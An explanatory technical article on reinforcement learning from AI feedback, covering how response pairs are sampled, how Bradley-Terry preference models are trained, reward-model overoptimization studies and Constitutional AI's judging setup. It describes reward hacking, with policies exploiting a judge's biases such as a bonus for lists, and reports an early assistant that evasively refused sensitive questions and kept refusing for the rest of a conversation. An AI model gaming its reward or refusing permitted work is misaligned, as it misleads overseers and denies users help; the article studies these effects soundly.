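# AI-judged comparisons as a reward signal: how response pairs are sampled, how preference models are trained on them, and what biases they carry

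## Sampled answers, comparisons and the preference model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) shapes a language model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a second language model, the AI judge, picks the better one. A third model, the preference model, learns from many such comparisons to score any single answer, and the first model then trains to write answers that score well. RLAIF takes most of its other steps from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the answers.

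Many authors call the preference model a "reward model" and the AI judge a "labeler", "feedback model" or "LLM-as-a-judge". The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) apply these terms to language models, where the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the choice of the next piece of text.

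### Two answers from one model

Take an invented prompt, "Why is the sea salty?" A language model answers it one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It first turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, h, which has 4,096 entries in a model such as LLaMA 7B. For every token i in its vocabulary it also holds a learned list of the same length, w_i. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products (plus a small constant for each token) gives that token's score, z_i. The scores then become probabilities:

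p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i/T). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens.

T is the sampling temperature. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, where a hotter system spreads more evenly over its possible states. Suppose only three tokens could start the answer: "Rivers" with a score of 2, "Rain" with 1 and "Salt" with 0. Changing the temperature changes their probabilities but not their scores.

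| T | "Rivers" | "Rain" | "Salt" | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.61 |

The last column is the chance that two draws differ. It equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, because each squared probability is the chance that both draws land on that token. With three tokens, its maximum is two thirds, reached when all three are equally likely. Small differences at one token add up over a whole answer. If every position had these same three scores, two ten-token answers would be identical about 7% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 0.1% of the time at T = 1. Temperature also changes which contrasts turn up. The chance that one answer opens with "Rivers" and the other with "Salt" is 3% at T = 0.5 and 12% at T = 1.

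Developers often trim the list of tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2 in the example, "Salt" drops out, and at T = 1 the chance that two draws differ falls from 0.49 to 0.39.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. Both answers then begin with "Rivers" and remain identical to the end, which leaves a judge nothing to compare. Hydari and Iqbal explain that commercial services process many users' requests together, and that the composition of a batch can change the scores very slightly, which is enough to flip a near tie. Two supposedly identical answers can then diverge, but this is not a sensible way to get variety.

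Suppose the program runs at T = 1 and draws "Rivers" the first time and "Salt" the second. Answer A becomes "Rivers wash minerals out of rock and into the sea, and the salt stays behind when water evaporates." Answer B becomes "Salt has always been in the sea, so the water tastes of it." Two answers to the same prompt that are to be compared, like these, are called a response pair. The pair is on-policy if both answers come from the model being trained.

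### Why comparisons instead of grades

A judge can grade each answer from 1 to 5 or say which of two answers is better, and most developers ask for the comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. They found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people wanted. Comparing answers is also easier than writing a good one, and Lambert (2025) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this applies to AI judges as well as human ones.

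There is less evidence than one might expect that comparisons are more reliable than grades, even though two graders may disagree about what a 4 means while agreeing about which answer is better. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly with machine translations. Sixteen students graded 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen students judged the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.23 for the grades and 0.24 for the pairs. Rescaling everyone's grades to the same average and spread, to correct for each grader's personal habits, raised agreement on grades to 0.28. Raters were more consistent with themselves on repeated pairs (0.51) than on repeated grades (0.40), but with so few raters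 the difference was not statistically significant. Models that learned to predict the rescaled grades also ranked translations better than models that learned from the pairs.

This was a small study of human raters on a single task, so it is weak evidence about AI judges. It does suggest that comparisons are worth using more for their convenience than for their accuracy. Judges can compare answers without a shared grading scale, and a developer who already has grades can turn them into comparisons by pairing a higher-graded answer with a lower-graded one.

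A comparison doesn't record whether both answers are good or both are bad. If the model had produced two wrong explanations of why the sea is salty, the judge would still have picked a winner. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer in such data is often only the less bad one.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and the judge has supplied only winners. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

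P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives nearly 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1.2 and A should win about 77% of the time.

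Comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Adding 100 to both scores in a pair would therefore change nothing. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, each prompt's scores can also have a different zero point. If an answer about the sea scores 1.4 and a poem written for another prompt scores 0.9, that is no evidence that the first is better.

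The Bradley-Terry model also makes several assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences never form a cycle, a single number captures quality, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference who labels the data. It adds that real data often violate them. If answer A beats answer B 77% of the time and B beats answer C 77% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 92% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

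To score answers that haven't been compared, developers build the preference model from a language model. They replace its final layer, which holds one list of numbers w_i for each token in the vocabulary, with a single list. The network takes the prompt and the complete answer as input, and the multiply-and-add step that used to score a token now produces one number, r, for the whole text. Training adjusts the new list and usually the rest of the network.

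A hard label names the winner and says no more. For a winner w and a loser l, the training loss is

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where log is the natural logarithm. With the scores above, a label in favour of A costs 0.26 and a label in favour of B would cost 1.46. Training changes the scores so as to lower the average loss over all comparisons. The pressure on the gap equals one minus the probability that the model had given to the actual winner, so the surprising label (0.77) pushes more than three times as hard as the expected one (0.23).

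With a hard label, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss on that pair, so the pair alone sets no limit on the gap. Other comparisons limit how far the scores move apart, and developers commonly go through the data only once, which Lambert describes as a guard against overfitting (memorising the training examples). Hard labels can also discard information the judge gave. In some early work, human raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, and the researchers then reduced each mark to a winner and a loser.

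A soft label keeps that information. It is a probability p that A is the better answer, and the loss becomes the cross-entropy between the label and the model's prediction:

L = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

Setting p = 1 gives back the hard-label loss, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes for a more general version of the formula. Christiano and colleagues used the value 0.5 when a rater called two clips equally good. The slope of the soft-label loss, as the gap r_A − r_B changes, is σ(r_A − r_B) − p. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the label, which happens at

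r_A − r_B = log(p/(1 − p))

A label of 0.8 therefore has a best gap of log 4, or about 1.39, while a label of 0.5 has a best gap of zero. Errors in the judge's confidence matter a great deal when the label is close to 1. A judge that outputs 0.99 where 0.8 would have been right sets a target of 4.60, more than three times too wide. Hard labels can give the same target, but they need repeated judgments. If the judge picks A in 80 out of 100 repetitions, the average of the hard-label losses equals the soft-label loss for p = 0.8.

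Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model or a reinforcement learning loop. It keeps the hard-label loss but replaces each score r with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and a frozen reference model (typically the policy's starting point) give to answer y for prompt x, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

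### Accuracy, random error and bias

The standard check on a preference model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the labelled winner the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Label errors limit the accuracy a model can reach. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a model that always ranked the better answer first would score only about 80%. Pairwise accuracy also counts a score gap of 0.1 the same as a gap of 3, although reinforcement learning responds to the size of the gap.

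Wrong labels come in two kinds, which behave differently as data accumulate. Random errors follow no pattern and can fall on either answer, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or an AI judge happens to sample the wrong token. Suppose A deserves to win 90% of the time and the judge flips one label in five at random. A now wins 74% of the time, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A stays ahead. With 100 comparisons, the observed share will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and with 10,000 by less than half a point, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. More data therefore make the order of the two answers certain, but restoring the original gap requires modeling the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability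 of any win at or below 95%.

Bias is a systematic preference for a feature outside the stated criterion. For example, a judge meant to reward accuracy might in effect add one point to any answer formatted as a numbered list. A plain answer that should lead a list by 0.5 points would then trail by 0.5, and would win 38% of their comparisons instead of 62%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this error. It only narrows the uncertainty around the 38%, from about five percentage points after 100 comparisons to about half a percentage point after 10,000. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal the bias either, because the held-out labels come from the same judge. A preference model that has learned the bonus for lists will match those labels better than one that has not.

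Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human comparisons are high in noise and low in bias, while AI comparisons are low in noise and high in bias. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement. People share biases too, and Lambert counts wordiness and flattery of the user among the habits that pass from human labels into models. Liu and colleagues add that pooling raters with different values as if they were one person can itself bias the scores. Still, many people's individual quirks partly cancel out, whereas a single AI judge brings the same quirks to every pair it labels. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI comparison at less than a cent, so a developer using an AI judge can afford enough labels to make random error negligible, but the extra labels don't reduce the judge's bias.

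## How a preference model steers training, and how its errors grow (2017 to 2022)

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a training loop in which a policy acted, people compared clips of its behavior, and a preference model learned from the comparisons, all at the same time. The policy trained on the preference model's latest scores. With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Results on Atari games were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

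At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Unlike a game-playing program trained from scratch, GPT-2 could already write fluently, and careless training could ruin that. The researchers therefore penalized the policy for drifting from the original model, following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a text cheerfully or descriptively, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. It did less well at summarization, where after 60,000 comparisons it mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labelers liked these summaries, possibly because some used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

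*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) mainly changed how the labels were collected. The researchers trained the labelers closely and collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches, all between summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

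In 2022 the method moved from single tasks to general assistants. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on many kinds of instructions. The model first imitated answers written by people, then a preference model learned from comparisons, and then reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues describe this sequence as typical of modern training. The same year, Bai and colleagues used human comparisons to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless.

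### One training step

Take the prompt "Why is the sea salty?" again. The policy samples an answer, and the preference model gives it a score of, say, 1.4. The program then subtracts the penalty for drift:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

As in DPO, π_ref is the frozen starting model. It is identical to the policy at the first step, so the logarithm and the penalty are both zero. Suppose the policy later gives this answer twice the probability that the reference model does. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, and the reward is 1.33.

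Whether 1.33 is good depends on what the policy usually earns on this prompt. A separate network, the value function, estimates that, and the program subtracts the estimate. If the usual reward is 0.8, this answer did better by 0.53, and training makes its tokens more likely. An answer with a reward of 0.2 would fall short by 0.6 and become less likely. Averaged over many sampled answers, the update follows the policy gradient:

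E[(R(x,y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here b is the estimate, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the policy's weights that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The formula uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, which turns a sum over every possible answer into an average over answers the policy samples. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this average from batches of 512 or 1,024 answers. Subtracting b makes the sampled average less noisy. It doesn't change the direction on average, because probabilities must add up to one, so raising some lowers others. The calculation uses only the preference model's score, so an AI judge could replace the preference model.

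All the language-model work above used a policy-gradient algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Once an update has changed an answer's probability by more than a set proportion, PPO removes the incentive to push it further in that direction, which limits the size of each step. The penalty β limits how far the policy can move in total. This matters because training takes many steps, with each of Ziegler and colleagues' runs going through two million sampled answers.

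### The objective and its optimum

Averaging R over prompts and answers gives the quantity that training tries to maximize:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is measured in nats and equals zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from producing the same answer every time and keeps its answers near those on which the preference model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, people had been asked to judge only the style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they automatically adjusted β by up to 2% per update until the policy settled at a chosen divergence.

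The best possible policy under this objective has a simple formula. For a single prompt, write the objective as a sum over answers:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution, π*(y), and the objective becomes

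J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of that response's score, then divides by Z. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies these products and Z by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. It therefore depends only on differences between scores, which are all that comparisons can determine.

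### How a small bias grows

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z, so the new odds between the two answers are their old odds times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their scores.

Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers contain a numbered list, and that the preference model gives lists an undeserved bonus of 0.5. Apart from this bonus, answers with and without lists have the same distribution of scores. The odds of a list start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. At β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies these odds by exp(0.5/0.1), about 148, so they rise to 37 and 97% of answers contain a list. At β = 0.5, the bonus multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and 40% of answers contain a list.

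| β | Share of lists, bonus of 0.1 | Share of lists, bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 65% | over 99.9% |

The smaller bonus would be hard to notice in the labels, because a list would beat an equally good plain answer only 52.5% of the time. A developer would need well over a thousand matched comparisons to distinguish that rate from a coin toss. Yet at β = 0.1, even this bonus doubles the share of lists.

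The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Raising the share of lists from 20% to 97% adds about 1.45 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that lowers the objective by 0.15, while the bonus raises it by 0.39. For comparison, one of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a KL distance of 250. The penalty also treats deserved and undeserved bonuses alike. A real improvement worth 0.5 points would spread in the same way, so a developer who raises β to limit the lists also limits the improvement.

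The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Tripling every score gap has the same effect as cutting β to a third, so an overconfident judge weakens the penalty because its soft labels stretch the gaps. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their preference model's scores to a variance of 1 on the original model's answers, which keeps β comparable across runs. The percentages in the table describe the optimum, and a real run may stop well before reaching it.

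### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher score from the preference model means a better answer. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse as optimization increased, even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the preference model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

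Mapping such curves in detail with human judgments is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" preference model of 6 billion parameters, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and 90,000 of those labels were used to train smaller "proxy" preference models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a policy to raise the proxy's score and tracked the gold score without optimizing for it.

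They optimized the proxy score either with PPO, mostly without the explicit KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but it does change the distribution of the final answers. The standard formula for the resulting KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

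One of their examples shows the problem on a small scale. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy produced "A sponge" as its best of 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado full of sharp debris, had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, though, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one had a good gold score again.

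Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL distance, and a and b as constants to be fitted in each case, they were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If the curves keep following these formulas, the gold score returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL distance for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, so a policy optimized well past the peak can lose everything it gained. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it at values up to n = 60,000.

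In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* hardly depended on the proxy's size, while *b* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. Above the threshold, more data always improved the gold score, and larger proxies usually improved faster. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL distance.

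Adding the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run by hand. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds more widely, choosing β amounts to choosing a stopping point, and the quality available at that point depends on the preference model.

Random error in the scores can't explain why the curves turn down. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, though they didn't test this interpretation separately. For example, if longer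 answers were better throughout that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after longer answers stopped being better.

The experiment also leaves out an error that matters a great deal for AI feedback, the gap between the labeler's judgments and what people want. The gold model both supplied the labels and defined what counted as good, so the curves measure only how far the proxy departs from its labeler. If an AI judge had filled both roles, a policy that learned to exploit the judge's biases would have scored well on both curves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own labels.

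### What later work added

DPO has no separate preference model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted DPO and related methods well. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

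Gao and colleagues had left open how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. In their simplified model, the true qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can improve on the reference policy by more than

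σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm comes from a familiar fact about picking winners. The best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. A larger KL budget than the logarithm brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift. In the simplest case, with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%.

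To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew with the square root of log M. This fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when added noise changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted just as well. The results are therefore strong evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but weaker evidence for the square root.

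Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and also reweighted those answers by exp(r/β) to approximate the optimal policy. They didn't train a policy, and they list policy training and human preferences as the next things to test. Their result fills a gap in the 2022 work, but it doesn't confirm that the same law holds in a full reinforcement learning run.

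### Stale preference models and the cost of retraining

A preference model learns from answers written by an early policy, but it must then score answers from a policy that further training has changed. The list example shows how badly the two sets of answers can match. When 20% of answers contain a list, only 4% of random response pairs contain two lists, so the preference model learns little about what makes one list better than another. Once 97% of answers contain a list, it must compare two lists in 95% of pairs.

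In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiments, the preference model captured only part of the goal when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

The usual remedy is to collect comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the preference model on them. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during a run, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far. They scheduled three quarters of the run's labeling for its first half. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the policy trained this way to one trained only on early comparisons 71% of the time. Retraining made no difference on the style tasks, probably because they needed so little data that the first preference model was already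 good enough.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds of retraining each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same from round to round, the total gold score is

k · (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b d log k

The gain from k rounds over a single round is b d log k. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so each early round adds more than each later one. This formula comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

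Every round needs new labels, which human labelers produce slowly. Ziegler and colleagues had to pause training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in large batches, which made quality easier to control but left the preference model out of date for longer. Labeling their training set took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days).

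Cheap AI labels make frequent retraining far more practical. The new labels correct cases where the preference model mispredicted the judge's choices, but they don't correct the judge's own bias. That bias can accumulate if the developer also replaces the reference model with the latest policy after every round. With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.5, the share of lists would rise from 20% to 40% in the first round, 65% in the second and 83% in the third. With a fixed reference model, it would stay at 40% after the first round.

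Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesize a more general problem, in which a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other over repeated rounds and come to share blind spots. They use this hypothesis to organize earlier findings.

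## The first preference model trained on AI comparisons (December 2022)

In the spring of 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described retraining their preference models and policies about once a week on fresh human comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their assistant was often evasive, answering many sensitive questions with canned lines such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable request, it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. It learned this habit because the crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) who compared its responses had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

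Changing what the crowdworkers rewarded would have required a new round of human labels. Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a language model make the harmlessness comparisons instead. The AI judge compares responses using a short list of written principles, the "constitution", so a developer can change the criterion by editing a sentence and rerunning the labeling. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons. The paper also introduced the term RLAIF. Lambert calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

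Bai and colleagues first tested whether a language model could judge which of two answers was better. They already had 221 pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but models now picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so they wrote 217 harder pairs. Some of these compared an evasive answer with one that was both harmless and helpful. On the combined 438 pairs, language models of up to 52 billion parameters were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, provided that the language models reasoned in writing before choosing. The researchers expected larger models to close the gap.

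### The model that wrote the answers

The process began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which complied with harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers prompted the assistant to criticize its answer and then rewrite it. In its rewrite, the assistant called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts while trying to bait a model into saying something harmful, and a language model had generated the rest.

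Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers. They call the result SL-CAI, referred to here as "the revised model". They trained it so that reinforcement learning would start from a model that already gave mostly acceptable answers. It also improved the comparisons, because two responses from the revised model are more likely to differ in how well they decline a harmful request. If both responses gave hacking instructions, the judge could only pick the less harmful set.

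### From two letters to a soft label

The revised model wrote one pair of answers for each of the 182,831 prompts. The judge was a pretrained language model with no training as an assistant. Its input held a few worked examples, the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two answers marked (A) and (B). The input ended with "The answer is:". The program then read the probabilities that the judge gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one.

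Suppose the judge gives "(A)" a probability of 0.30 and "(B)" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other continuations. The soft label for A is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The score gap that best fits this label is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, which is also the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities. The preference model is therefore trained to match the judge's log-odds with the difference between its two scores, but it scores each answer without access to the other answer or the principle.

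Bai and colleagues don't give the sampling temperature for these pairs. They write "We always sample at temperature T=1" in the section on the supervised data, but this refers to the revisions and the helpful answers. The paper mentions temperature again only in an evaluation that compares answers at T = 1 and T = 0. T = 1 is still the most likely value for the pairs, because Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) report sampling their own pairs at T = 1 in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a follow-up at the same company. They also tried other temperatures in one experiment and found a negligible effect on the preference model.

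The 2022 paper also doesn't mention showing the judge each pair in both orders. Since both answers came from the same model, a judge biased toward "(A)" would not have favored any particular kind of answer, but it would have made the labels noisier.

### Sixteen principles, drawn at random

The principles are one to three sentences long. One has the model choose the answer that is less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Another has it choose the answer that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Two are about manner rather than harm, for example which answer is the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial. Bai and colleagues describe their selection of principles as fairly ad hoc.

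The judge used only one principle for each pair, but the preference model learned from pairs judged under all 16. Suppose that for a certain kind of pair, twelve of the principles lead the judge to a label of 0.9 and the other four to a label of 0.3. The preference model's best prediction is then the average label, 0.75. Judging every pair under all 16 principles would give the same average with less noise, but would take 16 times as much computation. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this might produce better training data, but they did not try it because of the extra computation.

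Averaging over principles reduces the effect of any one principle's wording, but it can't remove a preference that most of the principles share, such as a liking for gentle phrasing, or a bias that affects all of the judge's comparisons. Bai and colleagues say that mixing principles made the preference model notably more robust than using the same one throughout, but they give no measurements. They did test the number of principles in the revision stage, and found that using more made no significant difference to harmlessness scores.

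### Soft labels and calibration

With the judge described so far, soft labels led to "much better results" than hard ones, though the paper gives no numbers for this either. The researchers suspected that the soft labels worked because they were fairly well calibrated. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives an answer a 0.60 probability of being the better one, that answer is better about 60% of the time.

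If a calibrated judge gives the leading answer a probability of 0.60 in each of 100 pairs, hard labels that name the leader are wrong in about 40 of them, but training treats all 100 as equally certain. Soft labels train the preference model towards a score gap of only 0.41. Hard labels can also amplify a judge's bias. Suppose a judge leans 55 to 45 towards answers that end on a comforting phrase when the answers are otherwise equal. Its soft labels train the model to add 0.20 points for the phrase. Hard labels favour the answer with the phrase every time, so only the other comparisons in the data keep the phrase's value from growing.

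The case for calibration rested partly on an earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters, as Anthropic's judging prompt did. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. A judge may therefore compare two answers well but judge poorly whether either is good enough.

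Bai and colleagues also found that the judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on the 438 ranked pairs, which supports the use of soft labels. However, the researchers had written those pairs so that one answer was better, whereas the pairs used to train the preference model were two samples from a single model and may often have been nearly equal in quality. No one checked the judge's calibration on the training pairs, and results from Kadavath and colleagues give reason to expect it to be worse there. Their models were worse at judging whether an answer was correct when it was their own than when it came from a smaller model, and their confidence in judging their own answers was poorly calibrated until they were given worked examples.

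### Reasoning before the verdict, and clamped labels

Because written reasoning had improved accuracy on the 438 pairs, Bai and colleagues also trained a preference model on comparisons from a judge that reasoned in writing. They used the helpful assistant as the judge because it wrote better reasoning than the pretrained model. After the two answers, the prompt continued with "Let's think step-by-step", and the judge wrote its analysis before the program read the probabilities of the two letters.

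These probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The judge had usually written down which answer it preferred before the program measured them, so the measurement mostly recorded whether it would repeat that choice. The worked examples encouraged this, since all six end by naming a winner. One describes two outlines of an essay on the fall of Rome as roughly comparable, then picks (B) because its sections are numbered as the user had asked, which turns a near tie into a confident verdict before the program reads any probability.

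A better estimate would average over many chains of reasoning:

P(A) = Σ_c P(c) P(A | c)

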